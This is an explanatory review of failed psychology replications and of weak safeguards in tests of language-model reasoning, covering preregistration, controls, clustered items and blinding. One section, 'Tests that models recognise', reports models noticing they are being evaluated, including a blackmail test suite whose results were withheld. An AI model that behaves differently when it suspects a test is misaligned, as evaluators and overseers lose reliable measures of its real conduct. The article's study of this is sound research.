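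The original benefit came entirely from the problem about machines and widgets, which 16 of the 20 students with the difficult font solved, compared with four of the 20 with the normal font. The groups did about equally well on the other two problems. In a separate sample of 300 Princeton students, half solved the widget problem, so the group with the normal font had probably done unusually badly by chance. If half of that group had solved it, the difference between the fonts would not have been close to significant.

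Alter and two colleagues later proposed that a difficult font helps only people who are able to solve the problems. Meyer and colleagues tested this with 2,145 participants who solved all three problems once told that the tempting answers were wrong. Before that hint, these participants had averaged 2.46 correct answers with the normal font and 2.45 with the difficult one. The difficult font slowed people down, from about 50 seconds to 53, but perhaps only because it took longer to read. It did not make them less confident, nor did it widen their pupils, which mental effort usually does.

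The 2007 paper also reported that a difficult font helped people judge syllogisms. Its 41 participants solved 64 per cent of them in the difficult font and 42 per cent in the normal one. For Many Labs 2, Klein and colleagues repeated this experiment with 2,580 people in English-speaking laboratories, who solved an average of 1.10 syllogisms in the difficult font and 1.13 in the normal one. The result for all 6,935 participants was the same. Collins (2025) reports in *The study that just won't die* that four of five earlier replications had failed and that forecasters had given this one a 32 to 42 per cent chance of success.

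### Lemonade and willpower

Another study tested the idea that deliberation uses up glucose. In it, 120 people drank lemonade containing either sugar or an artificial sweetener. They then watched an interview with words at the bottom of the screen, and half had to use self-control to avoid looking at the words. Afterwards, everyone made a hypothetical decision. As expected, people who had used self-control and had no sugar decided differently from the other three groups. The difference was statistically significant, but Replication Index's *Estimating Reproducibility of Psychology (No. 118)* (2018) reports that a replication with 169 people did not find it.

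This failure is less conclusive than the one with fonts. If the original study had measured the effect accurately, a replication of that size would have had nearly a four in five chance of detecting it. If the real effect were half as large, the chance would have been just over one in four. FORRT's database entry for the original paper, *Toward a Physiology of Dual-Process Reasoning and Judgment*, lists no other replication, but according to Replication Index, other studies of glucose have also failed to replicate.

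### Which techniques change how people reason

Because many experiments depend on making people deliberate more or less, Isler and Yilmaz compared the most promising techniques directly. They assigned 3,667 people to 18 conditions of about 200 each and announced their hypotheses before collecting data. They left out difficult fonts, which had already failed. To check whether each technique worked, they compared how participants scored on the five-question test, and how much they said they had relied on reason rather than feelings, with the control groups' results. The table gives both differences in standard deviations.

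| Technique | Correct answers | Self-reported reflection |
|---|---|---|
| Long training on three biases | +0.58 | +0.35 |
| Short training on the same biases | +0.31 | +0.01 |
| Explaining every answer | +0.19 | +0.22 |
| Earning 20p for each correct answer | +0.18 | −0.02 |
| Recalling a time when careful reasoning helped | +0.06 | −0.04 |
| Having to wait 20 seconds | +0.02 | +0.09 |
| An instruction to rely on reason | +0.01 | +0.93 |
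| Recalling a time when intuition helped | −0.05 | −0.48 |
| Memorising five dots in a grid | −0.23 | −0.11 |
| A 10-second limit | −0.38 | −0.62 |
| A 5-second limit | −0.46 | −0.80 |
| An instruction to rely on emotion | −0.53 | −1.65 |

People told to rely on reason were convinced they had, but they solved no more problems than the control groups. People paid for correct answers solved slightly more problems but did not report reflecting more. An experimenter who relied only on participants' self-reports would have misjudged both techniques.

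Some of the successes are also uncertain. With 14 techniques to compare, one or two can easily appear to work by chance. Only the two kinds of training, the two time limits and the instruction to rely on emotion would pass a stricter threshold that allows for this. When Isler and Yilmaz made separate comparisons with each of the two control groups, payment and explanation each outperformed only one. An earlier study by the same researchers found a larger benefit from explanation (0.47 standard deviations), but other studies have found no benefit or even harm.

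The training may have worked partly because it used the same kind of trick question as the test. Time limits made people give the tempting wrong answer more often, but they also increased other kinds of mistakes, which memorising dots did not do. Only 30 per cent of answers met the five-second limit.

Isler and Yilmaz also tried the two-response design, with a five-second limit for the first answer and a forced wait before the second. First answers were worse than the control groups' answers, and second answers were about as good as them. The second stage therefore seems to return people to their ordinary thinking rather than make them deliberate more than usual. The finding that many correct final answers were correct from the start still stands, but the final answers don't show what people could do with unusual effort.

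### Why findings fail

The smallest difference that counts as significant depends on the size of the study. With 20 people in each group, as in the first font experiment, it is

d = 2.02 × √(2/20) ≈ 0.64

If a difficult font raised scores by 0.2 standard deviations, an experiment of this size would detect the effect only about 9 per cent of the time, and would then overestimate it by a factor of at least three. If researchers publish only their significant results, the literature accumulates exaggerated effects and false positives.

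Researchers can also make chance findings more likely by choosing how to analyse the data after seeing them. The syllogism experiment used six syllogisms but reported results for only two, on the grounds that the others were too easy or too hard. That is a reasonable argument, but it could also have justified reporting different syllogisms if those had shown the effect. Klein and colleagues avoided this problem by deciding in advance to exclude syllogisms that fewer than 25 per cent or more than 75 per cent of a sample solved. They also analysed the original two syllogisms separately and again found no benefit.

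A test with few problems makes all this worse, because one odd result can determine the average, as the widget problem did. Without a manipulation check, researchers can't tell whether a technique had no effect on people's answers because the theory is wrong or because the technique never changed how much they deliberated.

Baumeister, an author of the original lemonade study, has defended the older research by arguing that participants in large replications may be less engaged and that replicators have different incentives from original researchers. Low engagement could well hide an effect that depends on an absorbing task. But it explains the font results poorly, because the replications included students working on paper at Yale, and the large project that found no benefit for syllogisms also clearly reproduced the classic judgment effects.

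### Stable effects with disputed explanations

A dispute about what causes an effect is different from a failed replication, which casts doubt on whether the effect exists. Psychologists still disagree about why people choose the wrong cards in the Wason selection task and accept invalid arguments with believable conclusions, but they agree that people do both.

The trolley problem is another case where the finding replicated but its explanation has weak support. In Many Labs 2, people were much more likely to find it acceptable to divert the trolley than to push the man. Joshua Greene attributes this to a strong intuitive reaction against pushing someone, which deliberation seldom overrides. If he is right, encouraging deliberation should make people more willing to sacrifice one person for five, and hindering it should make them less willing. Rehren (2024), in *The effect of cognitive load,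 ego depletion, induction and time restriction*, combined 68 studies that tested this prediction on a total of 14,003 participants. The average effect was only 0.06 standard deviations and not quite statistically significant.

This weakens Greene's explanation but doesn't refute it, because many of the studies didn't check whether their manipulations worked, and some used time delays or instructions to think carefully, which had little effect in Isler and Yilmaz's comparison. People still answer the two dilemmas differently, so a model that does too reproduces a real human pattern, whatever causes that pattern in people.

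### When a model reproduces a false finding

Findings that failed to replicate are still common in the text that language models learn from. Collins found the claim about difficult fonts in an article on AI tools in *Harvard Business Review* in November 2025. By then, the original paper had been cited 1,442 times, while two papers reporting failed replications had been cited only 349 and 139 times. Suppose a researcher tells a model that a problem is printed in a difficult font, without changing the text it receives, and the model answers more carefully. It can't have had trouble reading, so it most likely learned from its training text how people are supposed to behave. A careless researcher might report this as human-like reasoning, although people don't behave that way.

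High agreement with published studies can therefore be a bad sign. In *Can AI replace human subjects?*, Cui, Li and Zhou (2024) ran 154 psychological experiments on GPT-4. According to *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026), GPT-4 reproduced 73 to 81 per cent of the main effects, which were often larger than in people. It also produced significant results where the original studies had found none. In *Using Large Language Models to Create AI Personas for Replication* (2024), simulated participants reproduced 84 of 111 main effects from research on the media. The large replication projects, which used new human participants, reproduced a much smaller share of effects, but they tested different findings. Unless people have repeated the same experiments, nobody can tell how many of the effects the models reproduced are real.

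*This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) reviewed attempts to validate models as stand-ins for people and found that few considered possible errors in the human results. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026) proposes a direct test of whether models have absorbed the literature's bias toward successful results. Models would read the plans of 200 to 500 completed clinical trials and estimate each one's chance of success, and researchers would check whether the estimates were too high for the trials that failed. The paper doesn't report any results.

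### Models tested on both kinds of finding

Many Labs 2 allows a better test because it shows which of the effects it examined appear in people. Park and colleagues gave 14 of its studies to GPT-3.5, about 1,000 times each. They could not analyse six of the studies because the model gave nearly the same answer every time. In *Identifying Non-Replicable Social Science Studies with Language Models*, Saynova, Hansson and colleagues (2025) gave the same 14 studies to four other models. The table shows how many of the original effects each model showed at a temperature of 1.0, excluding studies without usable answers.

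| Model | Effects that replicated in people | Effects that failed in people |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| GPT-4o | 2 of 6 | 3 of 5 |
| Llama 3 8B | 4 of 8 | 0 of 4 |
| Qwen 2 7B | 3 of 8 | 0 of 4 |
| Mistral 7B | 5 of 7 | 1 of 4 |

The three small models seldom showed an effect that had failed to replicate in people, and Saynova and colleagues suggest that models could help choose which studies need repeating. But the small models also missed about half of the real effects, and a model that shows hardly any effects will show few false ones. At a temperature of 0.1, Llama showed only one of eight real effects and none of the false ones.

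GPT-4o is the exception, because most of the effects it showed had failed to replicate in people. At all three temperatures, it chose the film star's kiss more often when the prizes were unlikely, as the original 40 participants had. In the replication with 7,218 people, the difference was small and in the opposite direction. GPT-3.5 showed the custody effect (d = 2.11), although this effect had also reversed in people.

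The models could have produced these results by repeating the literature, but there are other possible explanations. A 1 per cent chance of $50 is worth only 50 cents on average, so a model might stop choosing the money for that reason. None of the four newer models showed the custody effect, although descriptions of it were probably in their training data too. A model's agreement with a failed replication is not independent evidence either, because the Many Labs 2 results came out in 2018 and may also be in the training data.

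The size of a model's effect is not very informative. With the scarf and the coat, GPT-3.5 showed the effect at d = 9.25, about twelve times its size in people, while GPT-4o showed the reverse at d = −8.69. Values this large arise because d is calculated by dividing by the standard deviation, which is very small when a model gives almost the same answer on every run.

Wong and Maier's 2026 conference abstract, *Human vs. Large Language Model-Based Sampling*, reports pilot results that seem to be the opposite of Saynova and colleagues'. Models told to imitate a variety of personalities and backgrounds matched Many Labs 2 on 55.6 per cent of the studies that had replicated but only 14.3 per cent of those that had not. Without these personas, the figures were 16.7 per cent and zero.

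The two results may be compatible, because the studies counted different things. Saynova and colleagues asked only whether a model showed the original effect. Wong and Maier required a match in both significance and direction, so if people had shown no effect, a model that showed a significant effect opposite to the original one would count as a mismatch. With 1,000 runs, even a trivial difference can be significant, which makes it hard for a model to match a human result of no effect. Wong and Maier's abstract doesn't give the direction of the mismatches, so we can't tell from it whether the models reproduced the original effects.

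Changing the experiments would be more informative. Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) found in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* that models' answers differed noticeably from people's when small changes in wording greatly changed a question's meaning. A researcher could replace the kiss and the $50 with another treat and sum, then give both the original and the new version to models and to new human participants. If a model showed the effect only with the published wording, it would probably be repeating the study. If it showed the effect in both versions and people showed it in neither, the model would either have a tendency of its own or have learned the false claim as a general rule about people.

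## Safeguards missing from current tests of model reasoning

After many published effects failed to replicate, psychologists tightened their methods. Researchers who test language models have adopted some of these safeguards, but unevenly. Reviews of model benchmarks have measured how often benchmarks use a few of them, such as statistical tests and human comparisons, and most of the rates are low. We found no count of how many studies of model reasoning were preregistered, were repeated by another group, or reported a null result, only individual examples of each.

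Most of the figures come from the review of 445 benchmark articles by Bean and colleagues. It covers conference papers from 2018 to 2024, so practice may have improved since. The figures are also less exact than their decimals suggest. For the 46 articles that two reviewers read, average agreement was 0.52, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

### Preregistration

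To preregister a study, researchers publish their hypotheses, methods and planned analysis before they collect any data. This stops them from trying many analyses and reporting only the one that worked, or from presenting an unexpected result as one they had predicted. The medical registry ClinicalTrials.gov opened in 2000, and psychologists took up the practice later. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) states that preregistered studies tend to report smaller effects and more null results. Less selective reporting would explain this, but researchers may also choose to preregister different kinds of study.

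A researcher who tests a model chooses the model, the prompt, the temperature, the number of retries and the rule for reading the answers. Trying another combination costs a few cents. If there is no real effect and the researcher tries 20 independent combinations, each with a 5 per cent chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 per cent.

Vaccaro tested language models on 2,430 versions of an experiment on anchoring, the tendency of an estimate to drift towards an irrelevant number. The versions differed in factors such as the model family, the system prompt, the question and the distance of the anchor. Results ranged from strong anchoring to strong reverse anchoring, in which estimates moved away from the number. A researcher could therefore pick three models from different families that all show the human pattern and present them as a robustness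 check. Vaccaro's results don't show that anyone has done this, and some of the variation may reflect real differences between conditions, since a distant anchor could work differently from a close one.

Published papers often leave out information readers need to judge the risk. *Reporting LLM Prompting in Automated Software Engineering* (2026) reviews 286 papers from a neighbouring field. Only 16.4 per cent gave the exact model version, and 46.5 per cent mentioned that the researchers had refined their prompts. Where papers didn't mention refinement, the researchers may have used the first prompt they wrote, or may have tried many without reporting it.

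A few recent studies have preregistered their tests of models. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) locked its predictions, prompts, pass criteria and marking scripts before testing Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The researchers took particular care over the criteria because ordinary language is easy to reword once the answers are in. They kept the original file in place even if a criterion turned out to be flawed.

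*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) describes a stricter method, preregistering a protocol before the test model is released. This prevents anyone from tuning a prompt to that model's answers, though a prompt tuned to its predecessor may still suit it. The researchers tried 11 configurations on each of 14 existing models, preregistered their protocol on 25 March 2026, and then applied it to six models released afterwards. Only the first of the six, Grok 4.20, counted as the confirmatory test.

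A preregistered study can still depart from its plan. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), a registered study of hallucination and overconfidence in models, lists nine departures. For example, two raters were supposed to score every output, but each scored half, with an overlap of 600 responses. The researchers also recoded 247 labels for whether an answer was correct. These changes may have been sensible, but readers can judge them only because the plan and the list are both public.

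Researchers could also try many prompts and models, then preregister the version that worked as if it were new. Vaccaro's preregistration template therefore includes a question about how many prompts and models they tried beforehand. Researchers can still lie, but the question keeps honest ones from forgetting to mention earlier attempts.

### Control conditions and comprehension checks

A matched control condition guards against misinterpreting why a model answered correctly. Lin cites a finding that GPT-4's accuracy on a false-belief test fell from 97.5 per cent to zero when an object was *on* a box, in plain view, instead of *in* it. This resembles the result with the transparent bag of popcorn.

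Bean and colleagues report that 35.2 per cent of the articles compared their benchmark with others that test a similar ability, and 32.4 per cent included a human baseline. Neither comparison can replace a matched control, which changes one feature of the problem and keeps the rest the same. The paper doesn't report how many benchmarks have such controls.

Another kind of check tests the secondary skills a problem requires. GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems, is meant to test informal reasoning, but a model can fail its problems through bad arithmetic. GSM8K's makers gave their own model a calculator. Bean and colleagues propose letting every model answer with a formula, which the scoring software would evaluate. They also found that 21.1 per cent of benchmarks require answers in a structured format, which some models have difficulty producing, regardless of whether they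 can solve the problem.

Studies of people routinely include attention checks. In *Analyzing Repetition and Interference Effects in Memory-Constrained User Simulators* (2026), 241 people listened to passages and answered questions about them. The researchers discarded the data of the 40 who failed at least one attention check.

The equivalent for a model on the selection task would be to ask what the rule says and what could be on the back of each card. Researchers should ask these questions in a separate conversation, because answering them could help the model with the task. They also need to decide in advance what to do with a model that answers them wrongly, because otherwise they can discard whichever results they don't like.

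Manipulation checks are even less standardised. Lin includes them in a checklist for psychological research on language models, and warns that researchers who mean to change something of theoretical interest may instead change only the wording of a prompt. Halimeh and colleagues checked the manipulation of the reasoning setting in their shopping experiment, but no review reports how many studies include such a check.

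### Order and wording

Counterbalancing means presenting the answers in one order half the time and in the reverse order the other half, so that a preference for a position isn't mistaken for a preference for an answer. Order affects people's answers. *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026) reports that reversing the options in a survey question about attention to politics lowered the share of people who chose one of the end categories by about 4.4 percentage points. The effect of order on models varied in both size and direction, so researchers can't simply apply a correction based on human data.

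Suppose a model gets 80 per cent of two-option problems right when the correct answer comes first and 60 per cent when it comes second. It would score 80 per cent on a test that always puts the correct answer first, and 70 per cent on a test that puts it first half the time. The second score is fairer but hides the 20-point difference, so a good report would give all three figures.

The wording of a prompt can also affect results. Lin cites research in which models' moral judgments changed dramatically when the label "Case 1" became "(A)". Yet only 23.4 per cent of the papers in the software-engineering review listed prompting as a possible threat to their conclusions.

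Giving the same answer to every wording of a question isn't necessarily a good result for a model. On one set of questions about values, people gave matching answers to paraphrases about 85 per cent of the time, while eight of the nine models in *Artificial Societies Benchmark* did so 100 per cent of the time. That consistency would be good in a test of logic if the answers were right, but it is evidence against a claim that models respond as people do.

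### Enough independent items

Some problems are harder than others. In the listening experiment, the relative difficulty of the questions correlated at 0.88 between people who heard two different versions of the passages. A score therefore depends on which problems are in the test. Researchers usually want to draw a conclusion about a whole kind of problem, such as syllogisms, but they test only a sample of those problems, just as they test only a sample of people.

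The usual margin of error assumes that test items are independent. Many reasoning tests break this assumption because a program generates the items by filling a few templates with different names and numbers. If a model can't handle a template, it will tend to fail most of the items made from it.

Take a test of 200 items, ten from each of 20 templates, on which a model scores 70 per cent. Treating the items as independent gives a 95 per cent margin of

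1.96 × √(0.7 × 0.3 / 200) ≈ 0.064

or about 6 percentage points either way. Now suppose that results on items from the same template have a correlation of 0.5. (At 0, they would be no more alike than results on items from different templates. At 1, the model would get all ten right or all ten wrong.) The design effect, the factor by which clustering inflates the variance of the score, is

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ = 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5

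where m is the number of items per template and ρ is the correlation. The 200 items are worth only 200 / 5.5, or about 36 independent ones. The margin grows by the square root of 5.5, to about 15 points, so the model's score on problems of this kind could plausibly be anywhere from 55 to 85 per cent.

The table shows what happens with other designs at the same accuracy and correlation.

| Templates | Items per template | Total items | Effective number | 95% margin |
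|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 200 | 200 | 6.4 points |
| 40 | 5 | 200 | 67 | 11.0 points |
| 20 | 10 | 200 | 36 | 14.9 points |
| 20 | 50 | 1,000 | 39 | 14.3 points |

Making 800 more items from the same 20 templates hardly helps, because the effective number of items can never exceed 20 / 0.5, or 40, however many the program produces. Running each item many times doesn't help either, since it only measures the model's success on the same items more precisely. The researcher needs more templates. With as few as 20, the formula also gives a margin that is slightly too narrow, and a standard correction for small numbers of groups widens it to about 16 points.

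Comparing two models on the same items is easier, because a hard template is usually hard for both. The researcher can calculate the difference between the models' scores on each template and treat the 20 differences as the data. If the differences have a standard deviation of 10 points, the margin of error on their average is about 4.7 points. A 6-point lead would then be significant, even though each model's score is uncertain by 15 points.

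Bean and colleagues found that only 16 per cent of the benchmark articles they reviewed used any uncertainty estimate or statistical test to compare results, and they don't report how many of those allowed for clustering. Only 17.1 per cent drew any of their items at random from a defined set of possible tasks, while 12.3 per cent relied entirely on easily available data and a further 27 per cent did so in part. Almost half (47.5 per cent) used synthetic examples to enlarge the test. If those examples are variations on a few originals, the number of items will overstate the amount of evidence.

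Taking the clustering into account can change a conclusion. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (Sarkar, 2026) ranked eight versions of open models by how consistently they identified the structure of a prompt, then recalculated the ranking on repeated samples drawn from the original prompts. The ranking could be used to identify the worst model but not the best. The two worst models kept their places in 99 and 86 per cent of the samples, the top two in only 68 per cent each, and the middle four in 27 to 48 per cent.

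### Replication by other groups

A second group of researchers can catch mistakes that the first group repeats in every experiment. Melanie Mitchell's *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* illustrates this with a 2007 study of infants. Babies watched a wooden shape with googly eyes fail to climb a hill. One puppet then pushed it up, and another pushed it down. When offered both puppets, nearly all the babies reached for the helper, and control experiments seemed to rule out simpler explanations, such as a preference for upward movement.

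In 2012 another group noticed that the climber bounced when it reached the top, which happened only in the scenes with the helper. When the researchers made it bounce at the bottom instead, the babies' preference changed, and when it bounced in both scenes, the babies chose the two puppets equally often. A 2015 reply by the original study's lead author argued that the new puppet shows had made the climber's goal harder to recognise. In 2024, researchers from 37 laboratories repeated the original experiment with many more infants and found no significant preference.

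Mitchell thinks exchanges like the dispute over letter strings and scrambled alphabets are rare in AI. Most work appears at conferences, where reviewers tend to dismiss a replication or a small extension as "incremental". In this dispute, both sides learned something about what solving the problems requires.

Missing details make replication harder. Moghadasi (2026), in *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, checked eight papers on tests of AI agents and four on older kinds of benchmark. None of the eight agent papers fully specified the software environment in which the tests ran, and none reported the cost of running the models. One person did all the scoring, so the study is only a pilot. A larger review, *Code Benchmarks Should Prioritize Rigor, Reliability, and Reproducibility* (2025), covers 672 programming tests. Only 24.6 per cent of them documented the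 hardware, and for at least 205 the researchers had not repeated their own experiments.

### Null results

If researchers publish only positive findings, readers can't tell dependable effects from chance ones. Mitchell reports that people who publish sceptical results about AI often hear that the results aren't worth publishing because the models are improving so fast. That objection is fair when a paper's only finding is that an older model failed a puzzle. But it doesn't apply to a null result about a method, such as evidence that a test doesn't distinguish reasoning from guesswork, because a better model wouldn't fix the test.

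*Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement* (2026) reports that a preregistered study failed to get reliable measurements from language models used as observers. But incentives mostly discourage publishing such failures. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cites a review for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre that found nine systemic problems in AI benchmarking, including misaligned incentives.

### Blinding and Clever Hans

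In the early 1900s a German horse called Clever Hans answered arithmetic questions by tapping his hoof, even when his trainer was away. An official inquiry in 1904 concluded that his abilities were genuine. The psychologist Oscar Pfungst then found that Hans failed if the questioner didn't know the answer or if Hans couldn't see the questioner's face. People unconsciously changed their expression when Hans reached the right number, and he had learned to stop tapping at that cue. Pfungst couldn't suppress the cue in his own face even when he tried.

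Using a questioner who doesn't know the answer is a form of blinding. Psychologists now try to keep both the experimenter and the participant unaware of the result the researchers want. A computer program that sends questions to a model can't reveal the answer through facial expressions, but the researcher can still leak it by repeatedly revising the prompt until the model responds as hoped.

The people who mark the answers can also be biased, so they should not know which model or condition produced each answer. In the review by Bean and colleagues, 17.1 per cent of benchmarks used a language model as a judge for at least some answers and 13 per cent used human ratings. Most used exact matching with an answer key, which leaves little room for such bias.

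### Tests that models recognise

People try to work out what an experiment is about, and some then behave as they think the researcher wants. Psychologists therefore disguise the purpose, or ask participants at the end what they thought it was. Language models are trained on many descriptions of experiments, and the leading ones often show signs of recognising a test.

The evidence that models recognise tests comes mainly from system cards, the reports that developers publish about the safety and abilities of a new model. In the card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports that comments about being tested appeared significantly more often in the model's output than in that of its predecessors. The model's internal representations also seemed largely to separate tests from real use. This recognition had so far had modest effects on its behaviour. For Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic again found significant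 rates of test recognition, which the model didn't always put into words.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also has a section on metagaming in evaluations and training. Metagaming is, roughly, a model's reasoning about the test rather than the task.

More detailed figures exist for Claude Mythos Preview. *Evaluation Awareness*, a set of notes on its system card, says that an analysis of the model's internal activity suggested a suspicion of testing in about 29 per cent of transcripts. Anthropic also sorted the individual turns of these conversations:

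| Sign that the model suspected a test | Share of turns |
|---|---|
| None | 83.0% |
| Unclear internal signal | 9.4% |
| Internal signal only | 6.5% |
| Stated in words only | 0.8% |
| Both | 0.3% |

The model stated suspicion in 1.1 per cent of turns. The internal method detected suspicion in 6.8 per cent, but it missed most of the cases in which the model stated it. The true rate could therefore be higher than either figure, unless many of the internal detections were false positives.

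In October 2025 Anthropic declined to report full results from a suite of tests for extreme misbehaviour, such as blackmail, because Claude Haiku 4.5 so often said that it was in a test. The suite consisted of many similar variants of three scenarios, according to the company's explanation quoted in Willison (2025). A model that recognises one variant may well recognise the rest, so clustered items also worsen the problem of test recognition.

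These tests concern dangerous behaviour, and the effect on logic problems may be different. The selection task, which asks about four cards on a table, has no practical use, so a model will almost certainly notice that it is a test. It matters more whether the model recognises which mistake the researcher is looking for. A model that spots a trick question may check its answer more carefully than it would in ordinary work, in which case its score will overstate how well it reasons in that work.

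A researcher could measure this by giving the model the same logical problem in two forms, as the usual puzzle and as an everyday request, such as finding which expense claims might break a company's rule. The two versions would need equally familiar content, or the experiment would only measure a content effect. The researcher could also copy each conversation and ask the model in the copy what the problem was testing, though the figures for Mythos Preview suggest that the model's answer would be incomplete.

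### Humanity's First Exam

Google's researchers built two safeguards, repeated trials and varied wording, into a test they released on 24 November 2026. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) describes 544 short problems that most people find easy, such as counting how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The problems come in 136 families, each with one original and three variations. *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) explains that the variations change the wording, objects or layout.

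The five best of 18 models answered 96 to 98 per cent of the problems correctly on a single try. The researchers also grouped each problem with its variations into a family, and counted the family as solved only if a model was consistently right across the variations and repeated tries. The same five models averaged 85.8 per cent by this standard, with scores ranging from 80.5 per cent to 92.4 per cent. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest. Across all 18 models, the gap between the share of families a model solved at least sometimes and the share it solved every time ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

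Part of the drop comes from requiring more correct answers in a row. If a model had an independent 3 per cent chance of error on every answer, it would get four in a row right 89 per cent of the time, but 16 in a row only 61 per cent of the time. The same rule would lower people's scores, because they also make occasional mistakes. The lower figure therefore doesn't show that the variations confused the models, though it gives a better idea of how reliable a model would be if someone used it for the same easy job all day.

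The results also do not estimate how often models fail at easy tasks in general. Kelly and colleagues included an original problem only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries, and only if it was simple to explain, relatable, and shocking for a leading model to get wrong. They had good reason to choose such problems, since a test that every model answers perfectly would be useless. But problems chosen for embarrassing failures will produce more failures than a random sample of easy tasks would.

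The test is also only partly about reasoning. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73 per cent of the wrong answers, and giving the models more time to reason helped much less with perception than with text and symbols. Applying the same design to syllogisms or selection tasks, with each family of problems crossing logical form with content, would better address the questions psychologists ask.

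### Proposals from research on animals and children

Several researchers think the best guides to testing models are people who already study minds that can't follow ordinary instructions. The developmental psychologist Michael Frank compares a language model to an alien. A scientist who met an alien would ask whether it had our concepts, understood other minds and could reason about causes. Developmental psychologists have long asked the same questions about children. Mitchell credits Frank with this framing and also recommends Anna Ivanova's *How to evaluate the cognitive abilities of LLMs*. Lin cites Ivanova to support the view that many psychological traits reported in models may be artifacts of the method.

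Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz (2025), in *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers*, want researchers to guard equally against overestimating and underestimating what models can do. Their example of overestimation is Clever Hans. Their example of underestimation is a test for dogs in which a reward disappears inside a container, the container moves behind a screen, and the dog has to find the reward there. Dogs did badly, and researchers concluded that they couldn't keep track of hidden objects. Later work showed that the dogs were following the container, and other tests suggest that they can track hidden objects.

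They see a parallel in arithmetic. A model receives common numbers such as 100 and 99 as single tokens, so a sum like 100100100 + 999999 is awkward for reasons that have little to do with understanding addition. Performance improves greatly when researchers reduce this tokenization problem.

Mitchell's own proposal has six principles:

1. Be aware of the human tendency to see human qualities in other things. A monkey that seems to be smiling is terrified.
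2. Doubt every hypothesis, including one's own, and design control experiments for the alternatives.
3. Vary the test items to see whether success carries over.
4. Be curious about the mechanism behind the performance.
5. Consider whether a failure reflects missing competence or some unrelated demand of the task.
6. Analyse the errors, and value negative results.

Analyzing errors has already revealed something about models that accuracy scores alone would not have shown. Mitchell cites a study in which GPT-4 made more mistakes when the correct answer was an unlikely piece of text, even though the task was otherwise equivalent. This pattern is a trace of the model's training to predict words.

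The six principles are good advice for designing an experiment, but they offer little protection against chance results. A researcher could follow all of them and still report a 6-point improvement measured on 20 templates, or choose whichever of 50 prompts gave the most favorable result. Vaccaro's template and Lin's workflow address these risks. Lin asks researchers to decide in advance what counts as one independent observation, to report how many clusters of items they have, and to rerun the study themselves before other laboratories try it.

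### When fewer safeguards are enough

Psychology adopted some of these practices only recently. Most of the classic experiments on reasoning took place decades before anyone in the field preregistered a study, and many used a handful of problems and a few dozen students. Missing safeguards make a finding less certain, but not necessarily false. The findings on the selection task and belief bias held up when other groups repeated the experiments with new rules and new people.

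Experiments on models also have an advantage over experiments on people, because anyone can rerun them. Horton and colleagues, whom Vaccaro quotes, see little benefit in preregistering an experiment that costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Others argue that publishing the code is enough protection. Vaccaro replies that the code reproduces only the version the researchers chose to publish and does not show the ones they abandoned. She adds that reviewers rarely have time to try alternatives themselves.

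The reply is convincing if nobody reruns the experiment. But a rerun with new prompts and new items is better evidence than a preregistration, because it tests the claim and not just the researchers' conduct. Vaccaro suggests preregistering a range of models and prompts and reporting every result, which would combine preregistration with reruns.

Rerunning a test may also fail to reproduce its results exactly. In Sarkar's study, 72 per cent of the combinations of model and prompt never gave perfectly matching structures when he repeated identical calls. Companies can also change a model without changing its name, and they eventually withdraw it. The physics study dealt with part of this problem by checking the model's identifier after every call and stopping if it had changed. Open-weight models are safer from changes and withdrawal because anyone can keep a copy.

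The safeguards a study needs depend on what it claims. *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (Burden, 2024) distinguishes between measuring how well a system performs on a test and measuring the ability behind that performance. For example, the percentage of mazes a system solves measures performance, while the size of the largest maze it can reliably solve is closer to a measure of ability, because adding easy mazes to the test should not change it.

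One success may be enough to show that a model can do something. A computer-checked proof of a theorem needs no control group, counterbalancing or preregistration, however many failed attempts came before it. Those failures do matter for estimating how often the model will prove other theorems. A company that wants to know how often a model will process its invoices correctly needs a representative sample of invoices and an accurate margin of error, but no theory of how the model reads them. Matched controls and checks become essential when a researcher claims that a model reasons from logical form, or that a believable conclusion misled it.
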